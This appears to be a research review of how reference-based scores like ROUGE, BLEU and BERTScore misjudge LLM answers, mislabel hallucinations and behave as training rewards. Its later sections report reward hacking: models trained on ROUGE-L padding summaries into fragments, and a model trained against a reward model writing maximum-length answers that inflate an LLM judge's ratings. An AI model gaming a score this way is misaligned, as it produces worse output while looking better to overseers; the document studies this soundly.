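Many of these references weren't worth imitating. The makers of XSum used the opening sentence of each BBC article as its "summary" and treated the rest as the article. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) found in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* that people judged only 37% of these references faithful to the article, compared with 97% of the best model's summaries. Some of the other 63% may be true, because an opening sentence can contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't, but a model can't reasonably be expected to reproduce facts it never saw.

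Across the models tested, ROUGE-L scores computed against these references had a correlation of −0.27 with faithfulness. The correlation became clearly positive when freelance writers wrote new references.

#### What has changed since then?

Low scores for good answers become a bigger problem as models improve, because a reference is only a good target if it is at least as good as the answers compared with it. In *References Matter*, raters chose the best of nine summaries of each text, four written by LLMs and five by people. They chose each LLM's summary 11 to 17% of the time, and each human-written summary 9% of the time on average.

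In translation, human references also no longer reliably rank above machine output. Kim and colleagues checked where the human reference ranked when experts rated it alongside machine translations in the annual WMT contests. It came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024, where references ranked between second and ninth. A system whose translation improves on the reference loses points for differing from it.

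They also tested how naturally occurring errors in a reference affect a score. One set of German translations had two human references, so they scored the second against the first, using only the 288 passages where the second had no errors. The character-based score chrF had a correlation of 0.14 with human ratings when the first reference was also error-free and −0.16 when it had errors. Only 73 passages had an error-free first reference, so the exact figures are uncertain.

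#### Outdated references and other good answers

A reference can also become outdated. If it reads "the latest version of the program is 3.1" and the latest version is now 3.2, a correct answer that changes only the number gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 7/8, while an answer that repeats the old sentence gets 1.

Even a current, well-written reference is usually one of many equally good possibilities. *References Matter* used articles with 11 human summaries each and scored every summary against the other ten. The highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores for the same article differed by about 35 points out of 100 on average, while the gap between the best and worst machine summaries was less than 20 points. The score difference between two models can therefore be smaller than the difference between two acceptable references.

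### What do the remedies cost?

#### Asking for short answers

The easiest remedy is to tell the model how long its answer should be, but models may not follow the instruction closely. In tests by Goyal and colleagues, GPT-3 wrote the requested number of sentences 98% of the time, but its sentences were longer than those of the other models. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had to ask a GPT-3 model for 25 words to get about 50. Current models probably follow length instructions better, though in the 2026 Reddit tests one model still wrote almost three times as much as another under the same instructions.

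Showing the model examples has a much larger effect. In *ChatGPT vs Human-authored Text* (2023), giving ChatGPT summaries from the dataset first raised its ROUGE-1 from 25.5 to 47.9, close to the score of a model trained for the task.

A higher score doesn't mean the answers have improved. When Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues gave their best model five XSum references, the share of its summaries that were faithful to the article fell from 97% to 77%. Asking for short answers causes a similar problem if the product normally gives full ones, because the test then measures answers that users will never see. In the ibuprofen example, a shorter Answer C would probably leave out the warning signs.

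#### Extracting the answer first

Another option is to let the model write as much as it likes, then cut out the part that answers the question. Al-Matham and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for this. These are the correlations with human ratings for some of their 13 categories, apparently calculated over the models' averages:

| Category | ROUGE-L before | ROUGE-L after | BERTScore before | BERTScore after |
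|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Translation | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Sequence tagging | 0.54 | −0.24 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Summarisation | −0.39 | −0.75 | 0.09 | −0.60 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Extraction worked very well for questions with a short answer in the text. It made results worse for sequence tagging (labelling the words of a sentence) and summarisation, perhaps because Gemini was instructed to keep only the first answer when it found several. Summaries and most advice have no single short answer to extract.

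Extraction also requires a call to a language model for every answer, so a developer who can afford it can usually afford an LLM judge. When the same Gemini model graded the extracted answers instead of a formula, its average correlation with the human ratings was 0.92.

Extracting the answer with a fixed text pattern, such as taking whatever follows "Final answer:", takes less computation, but it fails when the model doesn't follow the required format. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 didn't follow the format more than 60% of the time on open-ended mathematics questions. Models that did follow it still lost points when the final answer itself was wordy.

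#### Adding references

If a program keeps an answer's highest score across all references, adding a reference can raise that score but never lower it. It can also raise the scores of wrong answers, so extra references help only if they raise the scores of good answers more.

In *References Matter*, adding references improved the scores' correlation with human ratings on the older summaries in *SummEval*. But ROUGE needed five to ten references to rank models as consistently as BERTScore did with one. For summaries by LLMs, extra references had no effect on the correlation or slightly reduced it.

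In translation, adding a second conventional reference didn't improve BLEU's correlation with human ratings, which was 0.75 with both references and 0.76 with the better one alone. This was because both references shared the same translationese, the unnatural wording typical of translated text. Freitag and colleagues recommend paying for a single reworded reference instead, though the resulting BLEU scores are much lower and can't be compared with published ones.

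Good references are also expensive. The freelance writers in Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues' study spent 12 to 15 minutes on each summary of about 50 words and earned $4 for it. At that rate, five references for each of 1,000 questions would cost $20,000 and take at least 1,000 hours. Paragraph-length answers by doctors or lawyers would cost far more.

Machine-written references are cheaper than human-written ones, and *In the Blind* (2026) studies them for languages that have no human-written references. It warns that any bias in how developers select these references affects every evaluation that uses them. For example, models that write like the model that wrote the references could have an advantage.

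#### Using recall instead of F1

Recall has no length ceiling, as Answer C's perfect recall showed. Xian and colleagues suggest adjusting scores for length in a way that gives credit for relevant content. The obvious adjustment is to divide F1 by its ceiling, but this turns out to be recall under another name. If m words match and the candidate is at least as long as the reference:

[2m / (c + r)] ÷ [2r / (c + r)] = m / r

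Recall encourages padding and doesn't penalise contradiction. An answer that contains the reference's advice about ibuprofen and then adds "but this is a myth, so take both" still has perfect recall.

Exact match, as used on ASQA, is a more selective form of recall that checks only for key facts. The length of the surrounding explanation doesn't affect the score. But somebody has to list every acceptable form of each fact, and the check misses false statements elsewhere in the answer.

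## What happens when ROUGE decides which answers count as hallucinations?

When researchers label every answer with a low ROUGE-L score as a hallucination, they mislabel many correct answers, especially long ones. A hallucination detector can then seem to work well even if it mostly detects answer length.

### The 0.3 rule

A hallucination detector estimates how likely a model's answer is to be false, usually without using a reference answer. Many detectors look for signs of uncertainty, such as a model giving different answers to the same question. To test a detector, researchers need answers already labelled as right or wrong, and they often have a program label them by comparing each one with a reference answer.

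In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. Many of their reference answers were only a word or a short phrase. They checked the rule by hand on 200 answers from each of two question sets. Later papers, including Qiu and Miikkulainen's *Semantic Density* (2024), used the same threshold with other models and questions. Others chose 0.5, according to Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*.

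*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers from 2020 to 2026 on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 28% used overlap scores to decide which answers were correct, and 39% used LLM judges. Only 14 of the 61 papers with automatic labels checked those labels against human judgements.

Most of these papers report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination as more likely to be a hallucination than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

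### Six detectors, two sets of labels

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues tested how much a detector's AUROC depends on the labels in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025). They had two models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, answer about 11,600 questions "as briefly as possible". The questions came from NQ-Open (Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and SQuAD (reading comprehension). They labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L at the 0.3 threshold and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

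They compared six detectors:

- **Perplexity** measures how unlikely the model found its own words.
- **Length-normalised entropy** measures uncertainty over several sampled answers, adjusted for their length.
- **Semantic entropy** groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.
- **Eigenscore** measures how consistent the model's internal representations are across sampled answers.
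- **LogDet** and **eRank** measure how varied those representations are within a single answer.

These are the AUROCs on NQ-Open. The last row uses the length of the answer as the only evidence:

| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.521 | 0.605 |
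| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.511 | 0.515 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

For Mistral, changing the labels lowered perplexity's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues report this as a drop of 45.9%, but they divide the difference by the lower figure. The drop is 31% of the original figure. Neither percentage accounts for the 0.5 that guessing would score. Perplexity's advantage over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, or by about three quarters.

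The labels also changed which detector looked best. eRank came first of the six for both models with ROUGE labels, but semantic entropy came first with the judge's labels. Janiak and colleagues had themselves adapted eRank to detect hallucinations, and they give it as an example of how ROUGE can mislead people developing new methods.

Across both models and all three question sets, 28 of the 36 AUROCs fell and 8 rose. For Llama on TriviaQA, the AUROC for semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832. The drops for Mistral are large, but the paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" is too strong.

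### Which labels were closer to human judgement?

ROUGE labelled 7.8% of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open as correct, while the judge labelled 39.0% as correct. So by the judge's standard, at least a third of the answers that ROUGE labelled as hallucinations were correct.

To find out which was right, Janiak and colleagues had three people label 200 of these answers. Precision here means the share of flagged answers that really were hallucinations, and recall means the share of hallucinations that a method flagged:

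| Labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.401 | 0.957 |
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 |

These figures fit a sample with 70 real hallucinations. Both methods flagged 67 of them, but ROUGE also flagged 100 correct answers, while the judge flagged only 24 correct answers. In places, the paper describes ROUGE as having high precision and missing many errors, but its table shows low precision and few missed errors.

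The researchers chose cases in which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the figures don't describe answers in general. They must have included some cases where the two agreed, since both methods flagged nearly all the hallucinations. But a sample with many disagreements still makes the less accurate method look worse than it would on ordinary answers.

### Length

Three of Janiak and colleagues' examples show how the 0.3 rule goes wrong:

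| Question | Reference | Answer | ROUGE-L F1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 0.154 | Hallucination |
| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | 0 | Hallucination |
| How many episodes does season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* have? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.5 | Correct |

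The first kind of error was the most common. Because an answer's length caps its F1 score, any answer of six or more words scores below 0.3 against a one-word reference, even if it contains that word. In Janiak and colleagues' data, Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold, whether or not they were true.

This can also distort research on *unlearning*, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that 37.5% of correct answers had a ROUGE-L score below 20 out of 100. A researcher relying on the score could wrongly conclude that the knowledge had been removed.

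#### Why wrong labels can make a detector look better

Random labelling errors would make a good detector look worse. Suppose a third of the answers labelled as hallucinations are really correct, and the labelling program picked them at random from all the correct answers. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would then appear to score 0.70.

ROUGE's errors mostly affect long answers, so a detector whose score also rises with length matches the wrong labels and appears more accurate than it is. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and eRank's was 0.76 and 0.80. Semantic entropy was less correlated with length, at 0.44 and 0.63, and its results changed less when the labels changed. With ROUGE labels, length alone beat all six detectors on NQ-Open, which suggests that the test mainly measured how well they detected long answers.

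Perplexity's AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral may not reflect successful detection. The method treats high perplexity as a sign of hallucination, but Mistral's perplexity tended to fall as answers got longer (a correlation of −0.42). None of the published AUROCs is below 0.5, so the researchers may have used whichever direction of the score worked better. The area under the precision-recall curve supports this explanation. Perplexity scored only 0.664 on that measure, while random guessing would score about 0.92, the share of answers labelled as hallucinations.

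#### Repeating the answer

Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without changing the facts. With ROUGE labels, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four. It also rose on the other two question sets. The paper doesn't name the detector, but perplexity also scored 0.852 in the main test. Probably only the shortest answers still had ROUGE scores above 0.3 after repetition, which would make the two groups easier to separate by length.

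#### Is a long answer more likely to be wrong?

Length does carry some information about correctness, since wrong answers were longer on average under both the judge's labels and ROUGE's. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of several sampled answers was the second-best detector for Mistral, behind semantic entropy (0.713 against 0.732, averaged over the question sets). For Llama, it scored 0.721, lower than four of the six detectors.

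In another experiment, the researchers asked Mistral the same questions with different instructions about length. The judge marked 69.7% of the answers correct when the researchers asked for brief answers, 63.4% when they didn't mention length, and 60.4% when they asked for detailed ones. A longer answer has more room for mistakes, so some of this difference is probably real.

Some of it may also come from the judge. Valjakka and colleagues found that LLM judges often treat true details as hallucinations if the reference doesn't mention them. When the researchers removed such details from the answers, the share of correct answers that a judge wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The effect may be smaller in Janiak and colleagues' study, because their instructions to the judge included an example of a correct answer with extra detail.

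An answer can also be long because the question is difficult. When Janiak and colleagues made 1,000 TriviaQA questions vaguer, Mistral's answers got longer and the share of correct ones fell from 66.4% to 56.4%. Adding a misleading paragraph before the question hardly changed accuracy. In the main text, they call length a contributing cause of hallucination, but in an appendix they argue that it isn't a direct cause. The appendix's view seems better supported, since telling a model to write more also changes what it writes.

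### Would another score or threshold help?

Replacing ROUGE with BLEU or BERTScore would have made the labels worse. Janiak and colleagues measured how well each score separated the answers that the judge called correct from those it called wrong. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three question sets:

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.825 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.730 |
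| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.682 |

With example answers in the prompt, ROUGE's results rose to 0.921 and 0.878, because the models then wrote answers more like the references. So ROUGE can rank short factual answers fairly well, and much of the problem comes from applying one fixed threshold to answers of different lengths. The examples also made the detectors' results less dependent on the labels, but perplexity's result for Mistral on NQ-Open still fell from 0.804 with ROUGE labels to 0.632 with the judge's labels.

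#### Lowering the threshold

Valjakka and colleagues looked for the best threshold using 900 answers that a person had labelled for factual correctness. The answers came from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the threshold that agreed best with the human labels was between 0.03 and 0.07, far below 0.3.

Agreement was still weak. Cohen's kappa was between 0.35 and 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, when the researchers chose the threshold on one part of the data and tested it on another. Two people reached 0.81 with each other on a subset of the answers. GPT-5-mini reached 0.63 to 0.77 when prompted specifically about factual errors.

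Lowering the threshold mainly replaced false alarms with missed hallucinations. At 0.03, the best setting for Mistral, ROUGE-L wrongly flagged only 6 correct answers but missed 83 of the 153 hallucinations. An answer passes such a low threshold if it shares just a few words with the reference, and many false answers do.

*Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023) found that raising the threshold catches more wrong answers but also rejects more correct ones. According to the paper, a strict threshold is preferable for safety-critical uses, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one. That makes sense for deciding which answers to trust, but it doesn't help researchers compare detectors if the wrongly rejected answers are mostly the long ones.

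#### Testing several thresholds

Some papers report results at several thresholds. Qiu and Miikkulainen varied theirs from 0.1 to 1.0, and their own detector scored highest at every threshold. Its AUROC generally rose as the threshold became stricter, while most of the other detectors' AUROCs fell, so the size of its lead depended on the threshold. *FUSE* (June 2026), which estimates the uncertainty of models that answer questions about images, also used several ROUGE-L thresholds. Testing several thresholds shows whether a result depends on a particular one, but ROUGE still penalises length at all of them.

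#### How labelling errors change the ranking

Ilia and Aziz tested how much automatic labels distort comparisons between detectors. They collected human labels for four small models' answers to 300 factual questions, then ranked seven detectors using those labels and various automatic ones. For Llama 3.1's answers to TriviaQA, asking the model how confident it was ranked first with the human labels. The same method had an average rank of 2.3 with the more accurate automatic labels and 4.3 with labels of medium accuracy. ROUGE-L was in the medium group with a threshold of 0.3 and in the more accurate group with a threshold of 0.1.

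Label errors generally lower the best detectors' scores most, because the score of a detector that is close to guessing can't fall much further. Together with Janiak and colleagues' results, this means that inaccurate labels can make a good detector look worse than it is and make one that responds to answer length look better than it is.

### Do other hallucination metrics work more reliably?

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, studied a wider range of hallucination metrics, using four datasets and 37 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They found that a metric that works on one dataset often fails on another. For example, a version of BERTScore that compares an answer with the source document scored 0.83 on one set of question-answering data but 0.43 on one set of conversations. Random guessing would score about 0.50.

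A good weighted F1 score can also be misleading, because a metric can get one by labelling almost every response a hallucination. In another set of conversations, about 82% of the responses contained hallucinations. The same version of BERTScore labelled 3,804 of the 3,805 responses as hallucinations, and its weighted F1 was 0.74, slightly higher than the LLM judge's 0.71.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was the most consistent metric overall, with weighted F1 scores from 0.66 to 0.84. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't compare ROUGE-L with the human labels, so their results don't directly test the 0.3 rule, but they do cast doubt on using any metric on a new dataset without checking it there first.

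Even with better labels, detectors may not work on new kinds of data. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that leading detectors did well on the RAGTruth dataset largely because of a spurious correlation in the data. On new kinds of data, all the detectors they analysed performed about as well as guessing.

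#### Refusals

Researchers also disagree about how to label a model's refusal to answer. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. *CHORD* (2026), which uses an LLM judge because of the errors in ROUGE-L labels, groups them with correct answers. The choice matters for models that refuse often. When the prompt included examples, Llama refused to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, or 19%.

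### How far do these results apply?

Janiak and colleagues tested only two small models, and most of the reference answers were short. Larger models may make different mistakes. They may also follow instructions to be brief more closely, which would make the 0.3 rule less harmful.

Their main comparison also treats GPT-4o-mini's labels as the standard. In the human study, about a quarter of the answers it flagged were correct, so the AUROCs based on its labels aren't exact either. The larger GPT-4.1 agreed closely with GPT-4o-mini on all three question sets (kappas of 0.85 to 0.94), but two models from the same company could share the same errors.

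The results don't apply directly to long-form answers. A longer reference raises the limit that answer length places on the score, so a correct answer of 100 words could score above 0.3. But differences in wording would still cause many errors. Even a typical human-written summary in *References Matter* would count as a hallucination under the 0.3 rule when scored against other people's summaries of the same text.

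A single label also describes a paragraph poorly when it contains nine true statements and one false one. Valjakka and colleagues describe an alternative from 2024, in which Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 split model-written biographies into separate claims, then labelled each claim true or false by hand.

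## What happens when a model is trained to raise these scores?

Training an early summariser on ROUGE raised its scores but made its summaries much less readable. In 2025, however, training on BLEU made several language models better at following instructions. The results probably differ mainly because the reference answers used in 2025 were better than the models' own answers.

### How does a score become a reward?

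In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a program assigns it a number called a reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore can all supply the reward. A common method for language models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program scores each answer against the reference.
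3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's *advantage*.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

With ROUGE-L as the reward, the four ibuprofen answers would get these advantages:

| Answer | ROUGE-L F1 | Advantage |
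|---|---|---|
| A (wrong and dangerous) | 0.889 | +1.60 |
| B (correct paraphrase) | 0.154 | −1.16 |
| C (correct, with more detail) | 0.378 | −0.32 |
| D (doesn't answer) | 0.429 | −0.13 |

Training on this group would make the dangerous answer more likely and the other three less likely, especially the correct paraphrase.

Only differences within a group matter. If four answers have BERTScores between 0.84 and 0.85, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those small differences, whether they reflect quality or chance.

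#### Why is this a harder test?

When researchers use a score to compare finished models, they apply it only to the answers those models write. ROUGE doesn't check grammar, for example, but this does little harm if every model writes grammatically. When a model is trained to raise its ROUGE score, an ungrammatical answer that scores well makes the model more likely to write others like it.

*Best-of-N* selection is a simpler way to optimise a score. A model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 answers scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the score has a steady correlation of 0.2 with quality, that answer's quality should be about 0.5 standard deviations above average. Under these assumptions, selecting on a weakly correlated score improves quality slowly but doesn't reduce it on average. Quality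 can fall only if the correlation no longer holds among the highest-scoring answers.

### A summariser trained on ROUGE-L

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) first trained a neural network to predict the reference summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles word by word. They then trained it further, either with ROUGE-L as the only reward or with ROUGE-L combined with word prediction.

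For each article, the model wrote one summary by choosing the most likely word at each step and another by sampling words according to their probabilities. If the sampled summary had the higher ROUGE-L score, training made the model more likely to write it.

Crowd workers then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five people rating each summary:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
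|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the lowest human ratings. One of its summaries, about the racing driver Jenson Button, ended "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." The summary also implied that Button had finished ahead of a rival in a race that Button never started. Its ROUGE-1 score was 50.0, compared with 41.6 and 44.0 for the other two models' summaries.

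The fragments are probably a result of padding, because longer summaries can score higher. At a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.39, extra words raise the score if more than about one in five adds a match with the reference. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

ROUGE-L was still useful as part of the reward. The model trained on both ROUGE-L and word prediction had the highest ratings, perhaps because word prediction discouraged unnatural sentences. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combined ROUGE with rewards for important content and logical consistency, and people rated the resulting summaries as more relevant and readable than those of an earlier summariser. However, *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that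 using ROUGE as both the reward and the test probably amplifies its flaws.

### Choosing among 2,048 summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tested what happens as optimisation gets stronger, using Reddit posts and the short summaries the posters had written. They also trained *reward models*, language models that learn from people's choices to predict which of two texts people will prefer.

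A summariser wrote up to 2,048 summaries of a post, and a program selected the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or a reward model. People then compared the selected summaries with those the original posters had written. As the program chose from more summaries, quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower level. It also appeared to fall much faster after the peak, so the correlation between ROUGE and quality didn't hold among the highest-scoring summaries.

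The quality of the references also limits what optimizing for ROUGE can achieve. A perfect ROUGE score means using the same words as the poster's summary, and a copy of that summary can't be better than the original. Reward models don't have this limit. When a 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained with one, people preferred its summaries to the posters' 61% of the time. But this limit doesn't easily explain why quality fell with stronger selection. That probably happened because ROUGE was selecting more summaries that matched the references' words by accident.

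ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with people's preferences about 57% of the time for pairs of summaries from supervised models, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for pairs from the model trained on human feedback. The reward models still agreed with people 62% of the time on those pairs.

Reward models can fail in the same way. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised strongly against an early one, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until its predictions ran opposite to people's preferences. To limit this, they subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

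reward = score − β × log(new model's probability of the text / original model's probability of the text)

A larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. This would make fragments like those in the Button summary rarer, because a fluent model assigns them low probability.

### BLEU as a reward for modern models

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) first checked how often BLEU gave the higher score to whichever of two chatbot answers people preferred. They used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and excluded ties. Strong language models wrote the reference answers.

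With five reference answers, BLEU matched human preferences 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer and about 76 to 78% for two reward models. With a single reference, BLEU's agreement was over 72% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o wrote the reference, but 60.9% when the small Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote it. BLEU did best on writing and code, and poorly on mathematics and reasoning.

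These results are much better than the near-zero correlations on ANTIQUE's open-ended questions. Better references probably explain much of the difference. Some of BLEU's agreement may also come from length, since its brevity penalty favours longer answers until they reach the length of the reference.

#### What did training on BLEU achieve?

Chang and colleagues trained three models on the 5,000 prompts, out of 50,000, on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores. Nearly half of the 50,000 reference answers came from people and the rest from language models. The table gives average results on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge:

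| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, initial supervised training) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as with BLEU | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward clearly improved all three models, with results fairly close to those from the reward model. Training with a random reward did not, so the gains didn't come from reinforcement learning alone. But supervised training, which teaches the model to imitate the references, did slightly better than BLEU for Qwen2.5-7B and clearly better for Qwen2.5-3B when it ran for the same number of steps. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having good references, however the model learns from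 them.

BLEU's main practical advantage over a reward model is speed. In Chang and colleagues' tests, a fast implementation of BLEU scored each example in 0.0008 seconds, about 48 times faster than the smaller reward model.

Two of the paper's co-authors also compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 120 prompts, without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good on 67.5% of prompts, and the other did so on 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second co-author may have preferred the reward-model-trained version's answers more often.

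#### Were the answers more factual?

Chang and colleagues checked factuality with VeriScore, which uses language models to extract checkable claims from an answer and compare each one with Google search results. The table shows the percentage of claims that the search results supported:

| Questions | Supervised training | Reward model | BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (current facts) | 57.2 | 56.0 | 63.9 |
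| LongFact (long factual answers) | 82.6 | 81.6 | 84.9 |
| AskHistorians (history) | 48.4 | 45.0 | 49.4 |

The BLEU-trained model did best on all three sets, though only narrowly on two. On VeriScore's main measure, which also depends on how many supported claims an answer contains, it scored about the same as the reward-model version on FreshQA (60.5 and 60.7) and higher on the other two.

VeriScore also makes mistakes. All three models named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022, as the oldest living person, and each gave a different wrong date of birth. When checking the BLEU-trained model's answer, VeriScore accepted the claim that Tanaka was the oldest living person but rejected the claim that Tanaka was still alive. VeriScore also doesn't check whether an answer addresses the question.

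### Trained scorers for long answers

A month later, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) reported less favourable results for the older scores. Their paper, *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, compared ROUGE-L and BERTScore with two trained scorers. One was PrefBERT, a small model they had trained on 19,000 rated answers to judge an answer against a reference. The other was a general reward model that doesn't use references.

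They trained models on questions from ELI5, the Reddit collection, and on two other sets of instructions. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and four of the authors rated answers to 150 prompts on the same scale, without knowing which model had written them. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

| Training | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
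| ROUGE-L reward | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore reward | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Supervised | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

GPT-4 rated the 3B model slightly lower after training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore. Its rating of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell much further, from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and 2.47 with BERTScore. The human raters saw little change in the 3B model. After training on either score, its answers tended to be generic. For example, when asked to categorise three AI technologies, it defined them instead.

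PrefBERT did best with the human raters, but its published average rating of 3.36 must be wrong, because its ratings on the three question sets were all higher (3.5 to 3.6). Its real advantage may therefore be larger.

GPT-4 gave its highest ratings to the model trained with the general reward model, but people ranked that model's answers second to last. By step 60 of training, the model was writing the maximum of 1,024 tokens. Li and colleagues think the length of its answers inflated GPT-4's ratings. Researchers who relied only on GPT-4 would have chosen this reward model as the best.

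They also suggest that ROUGE-L and BERTScore gave too weak a signal, because the rewards changed little during training. But GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so small differences between scores don't by themselves weaken training. A more likely problem is that these differences were only weakly related to answer quality.

#### Results from 2026

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, tested BLEU again on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, with references written by GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-7B's average over five benchmarks rose from 11.6 before training to 31.6 after training with BLEU. Supervised training on the same prompts reached 36.3, and training with a reward model reached 37.3. Another team thus confirmed that BLEU can improve a model, but found a larger gap between BLEU and the alternatives.

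Their own method reached 39.8. In it, a language model first picks out key points from the reference, with keywords for each. The reward for a key point is the length of the longest common subsequence of keywords in the answer and the reference, divided by the larger of their two keyword counts. A second reward covers style, such as length and formatting.

Counting only keywords removes much of the noise from common words, but a wrong answer can still earn a higher reward than a correct one. Suppose the ibuprofen reference has one key point with the keywords "not take", "warfarin" and "bleeding". Answer A, which is wrong, scores 2/3 for content. Answer C, which is correct, scores 3/5 because it repeats two keywords, and Answer B, a correct paraphrase, scores 1/3.

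An LLM judge can use the reference more flexibly. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained two models to imitate reference answers written by DeepSeek-V3. Each model then used the reference to compare pairs of its own answers, and its choices guided further training. This improved results on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, by an average of 5.3 percentage points over the same method without references. Shi and colleagues also found this method more effective than training on BLEU or BERTScore.

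*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compared BERTScore with LLM judges as rewards for training a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activity. Training with the judges substantially improved two measures based on answering questions about the text, although the reconstructions had lower BERTScores.

Research reports often have no reliable reference to score against. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model by having an LLM judge compare its answers in repeated tournaments. The model scored 4.52 points higher than the best alternative on a research benchmark.

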